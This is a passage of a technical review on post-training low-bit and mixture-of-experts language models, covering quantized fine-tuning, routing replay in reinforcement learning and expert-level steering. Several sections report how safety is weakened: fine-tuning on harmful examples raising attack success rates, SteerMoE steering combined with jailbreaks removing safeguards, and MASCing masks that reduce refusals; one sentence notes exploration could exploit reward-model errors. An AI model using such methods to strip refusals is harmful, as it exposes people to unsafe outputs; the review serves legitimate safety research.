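It's also unclear how much of BitNet's preference training reached the ternary weights. Sifaou, Katti and colleagues point out in *TerMeZO* (2026) that small updates can flip only the weights near a threshold, and that BitNet models keep their embeddings, normalization layers and output layer at full precision. In one 3-billion-parameter ternary model, those parts hold about 4% as many parameters as the ternary layers.

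In *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BitNet b1.58 2B4T on school maths problems while storing the master weights in bf16, a 16-bit format. None of the ternary values changed, but the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose by 55.9 percentage points. When they counted the last number in each reply as the answer, whatever the format, the gain was only 4.9 points, which was not clearly different from zero. The model had mostly learned a style of answering, through changes to parameters other than the ternary values.

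Microsoft ran DPO at a learning rate 500 times lower than the 10⁻⁴ that Sahai and colleagues used in their main experiments on the same model. DPO may therefore have changed few ternary weights, although this also depends on the number of steps and the precision of the master copy of the weights.

### Losing an update during export

A model can also lose its fine-tuning when a developer converts the master weights to ternary weights for release. The official tools for three families of ternary models first round the master weights to bf16, in which neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. If fine-tuning has moved a weight only just past the threshold between two ternary values, this rounding can move it back.

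Sahai and colleagues tested this on Falcon-E-1B, a ternary model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. After fine-tuning at a deliberately low learning rate, the model solved 58.8% of maths problems in the required format. That figure fell to 0.8% after export. The conversion to bf16 by itself reversed 96.3% of the weight changes from zero to nonzero. When answers were scored regardless of format, accuracy fell less, from 58.8% to 47.1%.

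At the developer's documented learning rate, export made no detectable difference, but the model solved only about 16% of the problems before and after export. Writing the trained ternary values directly into the released file avoided most or all of the loss. Sahai and colleagues did not test refusals. But if preference training made similarly small changes, a developer who tested refusals before export would not be testing the model that was released.

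### Training adapters around a frozen base

A developer can avoid the straight-through estimator by leaving the rounded weights alone. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds two small matrices of continuous values, A and B, to each frozen weight matrix, so that the layer computes

y = Q(W)x + BAx

where Q(W) is the rounded matrix. Training adjusts only A and B. The slope with respect to B, for example, is (∂L/∂y)(Ax)ᵀ. The gradient passes through Q(W) on its way to earlier layers, but only as multiplication by fixed numbers. No step differentiates the rounding function, so the gradient is exact for the quantized model. The same path would work for RLHF or DPO.

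*QeRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning on 4-bit base models, training only about 1% of the parameters, and fitted a 32-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB graphics processor. It reports that rounding errors flatten the model's distribution over next tokens. The model then samples a wider range of answers, which could help it find better ones. To strengthen this effect, the method adds random noise that shrinks as training proceeds.

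The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems after training with three 4-bit formats:

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit base, adapters | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| NF4 base, adapters | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| MXFP4 base, adapters | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| NVFP4 base, adapters | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| NVFP4 base, adapters and added noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |
| 16-bit, all weights trained | 84.4% | 91.2% |

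All three formats introduce rounding errors, but only NVFP4 beat the 16-bit base. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that 4-bit models consistently outperform 16-bit ones, and suggests that something specific to NVFP4 matters more than rounding noise in general. On harder maths, NVFP4 without added noise beat the 16-bit base by 1.3 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.3 at 14 billion, but scored 0.8 points lower at 32 billion. Added noise helped the two larger models but slightly lowered the 7-billion model's average.

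*What Broke & Why* (2026) did not test the claim that rounding noise aids exploration, because the available hardware could not run NVFP4 as a true 4-bit format. It used NF4 instead, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained that way performed about as well as its 16-bit counterpart on five benchmarks. These results support using adapters to save memory, but the evidence that rounding noise helps learning is weak.

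*QeRL* rewarded correct maths answers rather than answers that people preferred. With a learned reward model, wider exploration might also help the model find answers that exploit the reward model's errors, but neither work tested this.

*BitRL* (2026) kept a ternary 2-billion-parameter BitNet model frozen and used reinforcement learning to train only small output networks to choose actions in simulated tasks. The part that chooses actions has about 50,000 parameters. This training doesn't change the text that the BitNet model generates.

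### Fine-tuning data or rounding?

Papers disagree about whether quantization-aware training harms safety more than rounding the weights after training. Al Hakim and colleagues write that it does, citing Chen and colleagues among others. But Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization-aware training generally preserves safety better, provided the fine-tuning data are harmless.

Their data on Llama-2-7B-Chat support neither claim very well. The main results compare LLM-QAT, which trains all the weights with rounding in place, to AWQ, which only rounds them. At 4 bits, the attack success rate was 16.9% for LLM-QAT and 42.4% for AWQ, but the AWQ figure comes from a harder test with altered sampling settings. In a separate comparison, apparently without those settings, AWQ scored 17.4%, almost the same as LLM-QAT.

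The choice of fine-tuning data mattered much more. Chen and colleagues gave three methods ten examples each. The indirectly harmful examples paired harmless instructions with replies that encourage the model to comply with anything.

| Attack success rate at 4 bits | Harmless examples | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM (rounding, then fine-tuning) | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
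| LLM-QAT (all weights trained) | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA (adapters on a 4-bit base) | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Switching from harmless to indirectly harmful examples raised LLM-QAT's rate by 66 points, while going from 8 bits to 4 with harmless examples raised it by less than 2 points. Rounding matters more below 4 bits. The rate for AWQ, which uses no fine-tuning examples, rose from 17.4% at 4 bits to 38.6% at 2 bits, and LLM-QAT's rose to 36.9%.

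Fine-tuning therefore seems to cause most of the difference between methods at 4 bits and above. The comparison lacks a control, which would be a 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same ten examples. As the closest substitute, Tan and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning itself blurs the internal distinctions that alignment relies on.

Training the 4-bit LLM-QAT model with DPO on Chen and colleagues' safety examples cut its attack success rate to 1.5%. A model with low-bit weights can evidently learn to refuse when the training objective rewards refusal.

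All these experiments began with a high-precision chat model that already refused harmful requests. BitNet had rounded weights long before its preference training, so these experiments can't show whether BitNet learned to refuse as reliably as a 16-bit model would have.

### Releasing only the ternary weights

Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T in a packed ternary form for running the model and a bf16 "master" form for training it. The bf16 form is an inexact copy of the original master weights, which are unavailable. When Sahai and colleagues rounded it to ternary values at high precision, 1.53% of the values, nearly 32 million, differed from those in the packed release.

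If a company released only the ternary weights, other developers would not know how far each master weight was from its threshold. In the earlier example, a master weight of 0.0086 needs two updates to change the weight in use from 0 to 0.02. A master weight of −0.002 would need 14, yet both appear in the release as 0. A developer could create new master weights, starting at exactly 0 wherever the released weight is 0, but then both would need 12 updates. Training on the same preference data would therefore flip different weights than it would have in the original model.

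Adapters would still work, because they need only the frozen ternary weights. But they add high-precision matrices to a model whose main advantage is its small size, and anyone who has the files can remove the adapters. *Low-Rank Ternary Adaptation for Fine-Tuning Transformers* (2026) makes the adapters ternary too and tests this on BitNet b1.58 2B4T and Falcon-E. Training these adapters still requires real-valued versions of their weights, so a developer who wants to continue that training later has to keep those versions.

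## Reinforcement learning in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has usable gradients, so policy-gradient training doesn't need the straight-through estimator that ternary weights require. But a small change in the weights can send a token to different experts, which abruptly changes the model's output probabilities. Reinforcement learning often relies on comparing those probabilities before and after an update, and large changes can make training collapse.

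### How top-k routing produces jumps

The standard design, as Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, gives each expert i a score based on the layer's input x:

z_i = w_i · x + b_i

The router keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Call this set S. The layer's output is a weighted sum of what those experts compute:

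g_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_{j∈S} exp(z_j)

y = Σ_{i∈S} g_i E_i(x)

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is its share. As long as S stays the same, y changes smoothly with the weights, and backpropagation gives correct gradients for the selected experts and their scores. When the scores in places k and k + 1 swap, one expert drops out and another takes over its full share, so the output jumps unless the two experts produce the same output. The scores depend on the router's weights and, through x, on the weights of every earlier layer, so an update almost anywhere in the model can cause a swap.

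Exact ties are rare because the inputs that produce them have zero volume. But Tran Huu and colleagues prove that an input drifting at random will eventually reach a tie, and that the first tie almost surely involves only two experts.

Suppose k is 2 and a single layer determines the log-odds of some token, log(p / (1 − p)). Expert A contributes 0, expert B contributes −4 and expert C contributes +4, each multiplied by its share. An update then moves two scores by 0.01:

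| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Experts used | Token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | A and B | 0.253 |
| After the update | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | A and C | 0.747 |
| After the update, with the old experts | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | A and B | 0.254 |

The second expert's share is about 0.27 in every row, so the log-odds go from −1.08 to +1.08 when C replaces B. The slope before the update predicted a rise of only about 0.001, because it accounted only for A and B.

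### Importance ratios

The policy gradient assumes that the answers come from the model being trained. Generating answers is slow, so developers often sample a large batch, split it into parts and make one update with each part. From the second update onward, the answers come from an older version of the model, which makes the training "off-policy". Training is "on-policy" when each batch gets only one update.

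Importance sampling corrects for the difference. If μ is the model that generated the answers, π_θ is the model in training and R(y) is the reward for answer y, then

E_{y∼π_θ}[ R(y) ] = Σ_y μ(y) · ( π_θ(y) / μ(y) ) · R(y) = E_{y∼μ}[ ( π_θ(y) / μ(y) ) · R(y) ]

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the token-level ratios

r_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / μ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is now the prompt. Long products vary too much to be useful. A thousand ratios of 1.01, for example, multiply to about 21,000.

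In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, show when a simpler formula is valid. They write each ratio as 1 + δ_t. If every δ_t is small, products such as δ₁δ₂ are negligible and

Π_t (1 + δ_t) ≈ 1 + Σ_t δ_t

Differentiating the right-hand side gives an update in which each token's gradient has its own ratio as its weight:

E_{y∼μ}[ R(y) · Σ_t r_t ∇_θ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

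If all the ratios are 1, this is the ordinary policy gradient. But one large ratio makes the approximation inaccurate. In the example, the token's ratio is 0.747 / 0.253 ≈ 2.96. If all the other ratios in the answer are close to 1, the exact formula gives every token a weight of about 2.96, while the approximation gives that weight only to the token with the large ratio.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues then split the ratio into two factors:

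r_t = ( π_old / μ_old ) × ( π_θ / π_old )

Developers usually generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and train with another, the training engine. Both μ_old and π_old are probabilities under the old weights, but the inference engine computes μ_old and the training engine computes π_old. The first factor is the training–inference discrepancy, which comes from differences in precision and in the order of additions. The second is policy staleness, which comes from updates to the weights.

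In a mixture of experts, each of these probabilities also depends on which experts the router chose, so swapping one expert for another can inflate either factor. The swap in the example produces a staleness factor of 2.96. If one engine had instead chosen B and the other C at the old weights, the discrepancy factor would have been 2.96 before any update.

### How often the experts change

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the inference and training engines choose different experts in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and 48 layers, to answer 2,048 maths problems in the inference engine, then passed the answers through the training engine with the same weights. About 10% of routing decisions (the choice of experts for one token in one layer) differed between the engines.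 For 94% of tokens, the experts differed in at least one layer.

The KL divergence between the two engines was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Tokens whose probabilities differed between the engines by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model.

The usual figure for changes caused by training comes from *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, by Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), also of the Qwen team. They report that each update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base changes roughly 10% of the experts activated for the same answer. They don't describe how they measured this, and later papers that quote the figure are not independent confirmation.

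Data in *PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggest a lower rate. At the end of a training run on the same base model with two updates per batch, 76.9% of routing decisions were unchanged, 19.6% differed by one expert and 3.5% by two or more. Because the model uses eight experts per layer for each token, this means about 3% of the selected experts had changed. Different training settings could account for the gap between 3% and 10%. At either rate, most tokens are routed to a different expert at least once, because each token passes through 48 routers.

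### Replaying the old experts

Routing replay records which experts the router chose and makes the training engine reuse them. The training engine still computes the experts' shares from its current scores, so gradients reach the selected experts and the router. In the example, keeping A and B reduces the ratio from 2.96 to 1.006. Zheng, Lin and colleagues write that replay allows the model "to be optimized like a dense one".

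They distinguish two forms:

- Vanilla routing replay (R2) reuses the experts that the training engine chose with the old weights. It reduces staleness.
- Rollout routing replay (R3), which Ma and colleagues introduced, reuses the experts that the inference engine chose while generating the answer. It reduces both staleness and the discrepancy between engines.

In Ma and colleagues' test, R3 halved the KL divergence between the engines to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level. It slowed training by only about 3%. R3 can't remove every difference, because the vectors entering the layer, the experts' weights and later layers may still differ, as *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes.

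Replay introduces a bias because it computes gradients with the choice of experts fixed, while the aim is to improve a model whose router will choose experts freely. R2 avoids this bias in the first update on each batch, because the weights have not changed and the training engine would select the recorded experts anyway. R3 can introduce it from the first update, because the inference engine may have selected different experts.

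### Which recipes stayed stable

Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested these methods on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They trained on 4,096 maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and tested on 90 competition problems. They deliberately made the discrepancy between engines large by generating answers at 8-bit precision and training at 16-bit.

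Each update used 1,024 answers. The off-policy runs also used clipping, which ignores a token when its probability has already moved too far in the direction that would be reinforced. Clipping applied to ratios above 1.27 in answers with above-average rewards and below 0.8 in answers with below-average rewards. It would ignore the token in the example if its answer scored above average, but the token would keep its weight of 2.96 if the answer scored below average.

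| Updates per batch | Most successful recipe | What went wrong with others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (on-policy) | Policy gradient with importance ratios | Training collapsed quickly without the ratios, and R3 brought no gain |
| 2 | Clipping and R2 | Training collapsed without clipping or without replay |
| 4 or 8 | Clipping and R3 | R2 could not keep training stable |

Zheng, Lin and colleagues suggest that R3's bias outweighs its benefit when the model has changed little, and the reverse after more updates. Once training was stable, on-policy and off-policy runs reached similar peak scores, so routing didn't prevent reinforcement learning from working. In the on-policy case, the basic algorithm needed only the ratio correction.

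The on-policy result contradicts Ma and colleagues, who found that R3 helped even with one update per batch. Their fine-tuned model averaged 71.8 on maths with R3, compared with 66.2 with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which uses the ratios but caps large ones. Training with neither correction collapsed after 60 steps. Zheng, Lin and colleagues point out that those runs lasted at most 180 steps and generated answers at 16-bit precision.

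A later experiment supports their position. In *Router Drift Control*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also generated answers at 8-bit precision and made one update per batch. On AIME 2024, a maths contest, accuracy was 77.7% without either correction, 74.9% with R3 and 80.0% with TIS.

Replay is also used outside these comparisons. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that replay greatly improved stability, enough to allow high learning rates that had previously been unstable.

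### One ratio for the whole answer

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduced in July 2025, leaves the router alone and changes the ratio. It replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over the answer:

s = ( π_θ(y) / π_old(y) )^(1/T) = exp( (1/T) · Σ_t log[ π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t) ] )

where T is the number of tokens. GSPO then clips whole answers instead of single tokens. The reasoning is that routing changes make individual token probabilities fluctuate, but the model remains a competent language model, so the probability of the whole answer should be steadier.

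This depends on the jumps cancelling out. In a 1,000-token answer where one token has a ratio of 2.96 and the rest have a ratio of 1, s is about 1.0011. GSPO's upper limit is 1.0004, so it would discard the whole answer if its reward was above average. If another token's probability fell by the same factor, s would return to exactly 1.

In Zheng, Liu and colleagues' experiments, GSPO trained stably without replay, while the baseline, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needed replay to converge properly. GRPO is a widely used method that scores each answer relative to others to the same prompt and weights each token by its own ratio. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned more efficiently. The Qwen team used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models.

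*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) proposes instead that this success comes from clipping whole answers, and that the sequence-level ratio may be unnecessary. It reports preliminary support from experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Replay still improves results when training uses GSPO. With eight updates per batch, Ma and colleagues obtained an average maths score of 66.8 with GSPO, 68.1 with GRPO and R3, and 69.0 with GSPO and R3. Training with GRPO alone collapsed at step 120. *Stale but Stable*, which tested training on answers from older versions of the model, found that R3 helped most when combined with GSPO.

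In its December experiments, the Qwen team went back to token-level ratios and found that dividing the objective by answer length lowered performance. GSPO's formula contains a similar division, but Zheng, Lin and colleagues did not include GSPO in the comparison.

### Letting the router move

Replay keeps the choice of experts fixed, while GSPO ignores which experts changed. Two later methods aim to account for routing changes without preventing them.

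Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed the router-shift ratio in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*. For each token, they compare the old and new routing scores of the experts that the old model used:

γ = exp( − average of | log ρ_new − log ρ_old | )

The average runs over those experts and all layers, and ρ is an expert's routing score. A token whose scores have changed a lot gets a smaller weight, down to a set minimum. The method treats γ as a constant during backpropagation, because letting gradients flow through it made a small test model collapse after about 40 steps.

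On five maths benchmarks, the method averaged 77.1, compared with 76.4 for GSPO and 71.5 for GRPO. The model averaged 74.2 before training, so GRPO made it worse. The lead over GSPO is small, and the results table doesn't include routing replay, which Zhang and colleagues say they tried and found to restrict exploration.

The ratio also measures how far the scores moved, not whether the router chose different experts. In the example, B's score fell by 0.01 and A's stayed the same. If ρ is a softmax over all the experts, γ is about 0.995, so the method would hardly reduce the weight of a token whose probability had nearly tripled, and clipping would have to limit that token's effect on the update.

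Predictive replay, which Dong and colleagues introduced in June 2026, tries to record the experts the router will select after the next few updates. A small predictor in each layer adds a correction to the router's scores while the old model processes the answers. The router picks experts using the corrected scores, and training replays that choice. Afterwards, the predictor learns to match the scores the updated router produced.

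The table shows average accuracy on four maths contests for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base:

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with R2 | GRPO with predictive replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7% | 35.8% | 37.6% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 30.6% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 33.2% | 33.7% | 41.9% |

These are large gains, but better prediction of the router may not explain all of them. The share of routing decisions with no mismatch rose only modestly, from 88.8% with ordinary replay to 91–92% with predictive replay, while accuracy improved by 8 to 13 points. The predictor also changes which experts the model uses during the recording stage, which could have effects of its own. On two other models, predictive replay beat ordinary replay by only 0.2 to 3.4 points.

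### Gradients that replay removes

In October 2026, Jin and colleagues proved that replay removes part of the training signal. Suppose the current router would choose an expert that the recorded route does not include. Under replay, the layer's output doesn't depend on that expert's weights or routing score, so both have a gradient of exactly zero for that token and layer. With free routing, the gradients are nonzero unless the expert's effect on the loss happens to cancel out.

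In the example, the updated router would send this token to C, but replay trains B on it and doesn't train C on it. C can still learn from other tokens, so the proof doesn't mean that new experts stop learning. Jin and colleagues also prove that replay can bias the overall gradient, but they don't prove how large the bias is or that it harms the final model.

Whether the missing gradient is a drawback depends on which expert the reward should be used to train. Ma and colleagues consider it an advantage, because expert B helped generate the rewarded answer and training an expert that took no part would add noise. Jin and colleagues want to improve the model as it is now, which means training expert C.

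Their alternative, router drift control, lets routing change but discards the answers for which it changed most. For each answer and layer, they compare how often the model used each expert during generation and during training. By default, they drop the 8% of answers with the largest average difference and apply TIS to the rest. The measure can miss changes that cancel out, such as when one token switches from expert B to expert C and another switches from C to B.

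With 16 updates per batch, this combination reached 77.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 70.6% for TIS alone and 61.0% for R3. The comparison with R3 puts replay at a disadvantage, because Jin and colleagues did not combine R3 with TIS, which on its own beat R3 by almost 10 points. The 6.4-point gain over TIS alone is a fairer measure of the filter. The combination also beat both methods on AIME when generation and training ran at the same time, though R3 was slightly ahead on a logic benchmark.

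Another option is to remove the jump. Tran Huu and colleagues do this by gradually blending in experts whose scores are close to the cut-off, which makes the layer's output continuous. They report better performance on language and vision tasks with slightly more computation, but they did not test the method in reinforcement learning.

### What carries over to preference training

Almost all of these experiments reward correct answers to maths, logic or programming problems. This reflects a wider shift in the focus of post-training from preference alignment to reasoning, where a program can check the answers (*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

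The routing problem should also occur in RLHF. The importance ratio contains only the model's probabilities, so it jumps in the same way whether the reward comes from a maths checker or a model of human preferences. The amount of damage could differ, though. Routing errors accumulate less over shorter answers, and a strong KL penalty may keep the weights closer to their starting point. But a learned reward is noisier than a maths checker, which could make an unstable run harder to spot.

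The most direct evidence comes from DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment. For general tasks, a reward model scored the answers using criteria written for each prompt. DeepSeek replayed the experts chosen during generation, as R3 does, and found this crucial for stability. It had used the technique since an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-0324. The report shows that replay is compatible with preference training at a large scale, but it doesn't give separate results for the alignment data, so we can't tell how much the preference training needed replay.

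DPO avoids part of the problem because it has no importance ratio between an old and a new policy. But the trained model and the frozen reference copy may choose different experts for the same token. With β = 0.1, the swap in the example would change the DPO reward for that answer by 0.1 × log 2.96 ≈ 0.11. DPO sums these differences over the whole answer, so jumps in opposite directions would partly cancel, as they do in GSPO.

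None of these experiments measured refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. Replay could change which experts learn to refuse without making training collapse, so a stable reward curve would not settle whether replay affects these behaviors.

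## Steering mixture-of-experts models

Because most experts are idle on any given token, it matters where researchers try to read or change a mixture-of-experts model's behaviour. They can work in three places:

- the residual stream, which is active for every token
- an expert's output, which normally exists only for the tokens sent to that expert
- the router's scores, which exist for every token and every expert, including idle ones

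### Steering the residual stream without disturbing the router

The router computes its scores from the residual stream, so a steering vector added there may also change the choice of experts. If R is the router's weight matrix and h is its input, the scores are Rh, and adding a vector u changes them by Ru. For example, suppose two experts' scores are the first two coordinates of h, and h is (1.0, 0.9, 0.2). Adding u = (−0.1, 0.1, 1) changes the scores from 1.0 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 1.0, which reverses their order.

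Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, found that such changes can weaken steering. On Mixtral 8x7B, which uses two of eight experts per layer, four existing steering methods had an average success rate of 9.5%. Keeping the router's original choices raised it to 51.8%. Their own method removes the part of the vector that affects the scores:

u′ = (I − QQᵀ) u

Here I is the identity matrix, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the router responds to. In the example, u′ is (0, 0, 1), which leaves both scores unchanged. The change can still affect later routers through the layers in between, so the method also corrects the scores at selected later layers.

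The projection leaves most directions available for steering, because it removes only those the router responds to. A router with eight experts responds to at most eight directions, and Mixtral's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so a random vector would lose only about 0.2% of its squared length.

Across six models, the method raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 41.0% to 58.6%. Ordinary representation engineering reached 42.2%. The projection reached only 46.5% with a plain difference of means, so much of the gain seems to come from a better way of estimating the vector. The main results don't include the best estimator without the projection, so the projection's contribution is unclear.

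Preserving the routing did not keep the effects narrow either. When Zhang and colleagues used the method to replace individual facts, the model preferred the new answer in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%. But it preferred the original answer for 22.9% of neighbouring facts, down from 85.0%.

Steering can work without protecting the router. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that ordinary residual-stream steering reliably changed refusals in three models, including Mixtral. They searched for the most effective location in each model, which may explain why their results were much better than the 9.5% above.

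### Do "safety experts" control refusals?

*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) introduced SteerMoE, a method that directly changes which experts run. It compares how often each expert runs on paired inputs that show opposite behaviours, such as safe and unsafe answers, then promotes or suppresses the experts with the largest differences. Across six models and 11 benchmarks, this raised safety by up to 20% and faithfulness by up to 27%. Steering in the opposite direction weakened safety and, when combined with existing jailbreaks, removed the safeguards completely in the worst case.

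Researchers often call the experts found this way "safety experts", which suggests that these experts produce the refusals. Marbut and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. They ran each model with no system prompt (instructions placed before every conversation), with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and with longer safety guidelines. In each setting, they measured how much of residual-stream steering's effect they could reproduce with directions taken from the experts' outputs.

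Steering a single expert reproduced 78% of the effect on average when the expert could come from any layer, but only 54% when it had to come from the layer where residual-stream steering worked best. These figures are ratios of success rates, and some of the models already complied with many harmful requests before steering, so leaving the models unsteered would score 27% on average. Counting only the increase over the unsteered model, the figures are about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, steering one expert in the layer where residual-stream steering worked best did not raise the success rate in any setting.

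The same problem affects a finding about system prompts. In the fixed layer, expert-level steering reproduced 76% of the effect without a system prompt and 46% with a safety prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention layers handle refusals requested in the prompt, while experts hold refusals learned in training. But the unsteered models refused more often with a safety prompt, which by itself lowers the percentage. Counting only increases in refusal narrows the gap to about 56% versus 42%.

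To test the "safety experts" directly, Marbut and colleagues counted how often each expert ranked first on harmful and on harmless prompts. They then compared steering directions from the experts whose counts differed greatly between the two with directions from randomly chosen other experts. The "safety experts" gave significantly better directions only in GPT-OSS 20B. The random experts did better in Mixtral with either safety prompt.

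There are several possible reasons why frequency was such a poor guide:

- Counting only the top-ranked expert ignores the others that run. In GPT-OSS, the top expert has just 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. However, GPT-OSS is the one model where the counts did help, so this can't explain the failures in the other two.
- An expert may help the model recognise a harmful request without helping it refuse. Marbut and colleagues consider this possible but did not test it.
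- Harmful and harmless prompts often differ in topic. An expert that runs more often on questions about explosives may simply specialise in chemistry.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for the topic explanation. They measured differences in routing with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Routing differed by 0.10 between harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and structure, and by 0.23 to 0.24 between randomly paired requests.

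These results are consistent with SteerMoE, because forcing an expert to run can change an answer even if that expert's output contains no useful refusal direction. But they mean that researchers can't infer an expert's function from how often it runs.

### Probing inside an expert

An expert may contribute very little even when it runs, so *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) measures an expert's contribution as its share of the layer's output multiplied by the length of its output vector. An expert with a share of 0.5 and an output of length 0.1 contributes 0.05, while one with a share of 0.1 and an output of length 4 contributes 0.4.

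Probes were trained on the units inside experts, using only tokens that the router had sent there. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, a probe that read just one unit often worked almost perfectly in mixture-of-experts models but much less well in dense ones. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts.

Two features of the test favour the experts. First, Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any expert in any layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while a dense model has one feed-forward block per layer. Second, using only the tokens routed to an expert can make the task easier. If 90% of those tokens show the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1, unless the researchers rebalance the examples.

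The concepts were parts of speech, LaTeX, code and types of ordinary text, so the study doesn't show whether single units also represent honesty or refusal.

### Forcing tokens through chosen experts

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) raised the scores of chosen experts across many layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sent colons in Python code through the experts that usually process colons in clock times. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 8.7% to 79.2%.

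Changing the topic was much harder. Experts associated with Chinese religious words made English religious words about seven times as likely as random experts did, but the total probability of those English words was still only 0.8%. Experts associated with money also raised the probability of money words, but those words stayed at about 1% of the generated text.

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that formats reinforce themselves, because each digit makes another digit more likely. Steering only the first four tokens still raised the share of digits to 60%. Refusals might behave similarly, since the opening words of a reply influence the rest, but the study did not test refusals.

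The intervention also increases the seleced expert's weight. The top-ranked expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, but the added score raised the target's weight to about 0.96. Setting the religion experts' weight to 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, eliminated the effect. Removing one expert that the router had chosen without intervention had no reliable effect on the related concept. The model may compensate for the loss of a single expert, so ablating experts one at a time could miss a function that several of them share.

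### Optimising a mask on a surrogate

*MASCing*, by te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), searches for a combination of experts with gradient descent, without computing gradients through the language model. To strengthen a model against jailbreaks, the method works as follows:

1. Record the router's scores on a set of prompts and label whether each one led to a safe response.
2. Train a surrogate model to predict the label from the scores. The surrogate is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the scores token by token.
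3. Freeze the surrogate and optimise a mask S, which holds one number for each expert in each layer.
4. Remove the mask's small entries, then add the rest to the real router's scores while the model reads the prompt.

The third step minimises

average of BCE( f(g + σS), 1 ) + λ · Σ|S|

where g is the recorded scores, σ is their standard deviation in each layer, f is the surrogate's predicted probability of a safe response, and BCE is binary cross-entropy. The second term penalises large masks, so that only a limited number of experts change. The surrogate takes the scores from before the router makes its hard choice, so the whole calculation has usable gradients.

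| Goal | Models | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks spread over several messages | 7 | 52.5% | 83.9% |
| Resist an attacker who adapts to the replies | 3 | 30.7% | 74.3% |
| Take no position on political questions | 4 | 31.8% | 75.4% |

The defensive masks raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 3.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by 3.8 points. Other masks reduced refusals in a chosen domain, so the method can also weaken restrictions.

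On the first test, SteerMoE reached 58.4%. When te Lintelo and colleagues kept MASCing's experts but forced them on or off as SteerMoE does, the success rate fell from 83.9% to 69.0%, so both MASCing's choice of experts and its gentler adjustment seem to matter.

### How faithful is the surrogate?

The surrogates predicted behaviour well on held-out prompts, with an AUROC of 0.911 to 0.975. But they learned from scores that the models normally produce, and a mask creates scores that the models don't normally produce. During training, te Lintelo and colleagues added random shifts to the scores but kept the original labels, without checking whether the real model would still have behaved the same way with the shifted scores.

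The defensive surrogates also had an easier task than their accuracy suggests. The safe examples were single requests from one dataset, while the unsafe examples were conversations from another and were usually longer. A surrogate could partly separate safe from unsafe examples by length or format, without detecting anything about refusals.

Tests on the real models are more informative. The table compares the full surrogate with simpler versions on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Accuracy is how often the surrogate predicts the label correctly, and success is how well its mask works on the real model.

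| Surrogate | Jailbreaks: accuracy | Jailbreaks: success | Politics: accuracy | Politics: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | – | 47.2% | – | 20.2% |
| Full LSTM | 94.5% | 89.2% | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| LSTM with tokens in random order | 89.1% | 57.7% | 81.4% | 34.7% |
| Small network on averaged scores | 87.8% | 55.2% | 80.9% | 38.4% |
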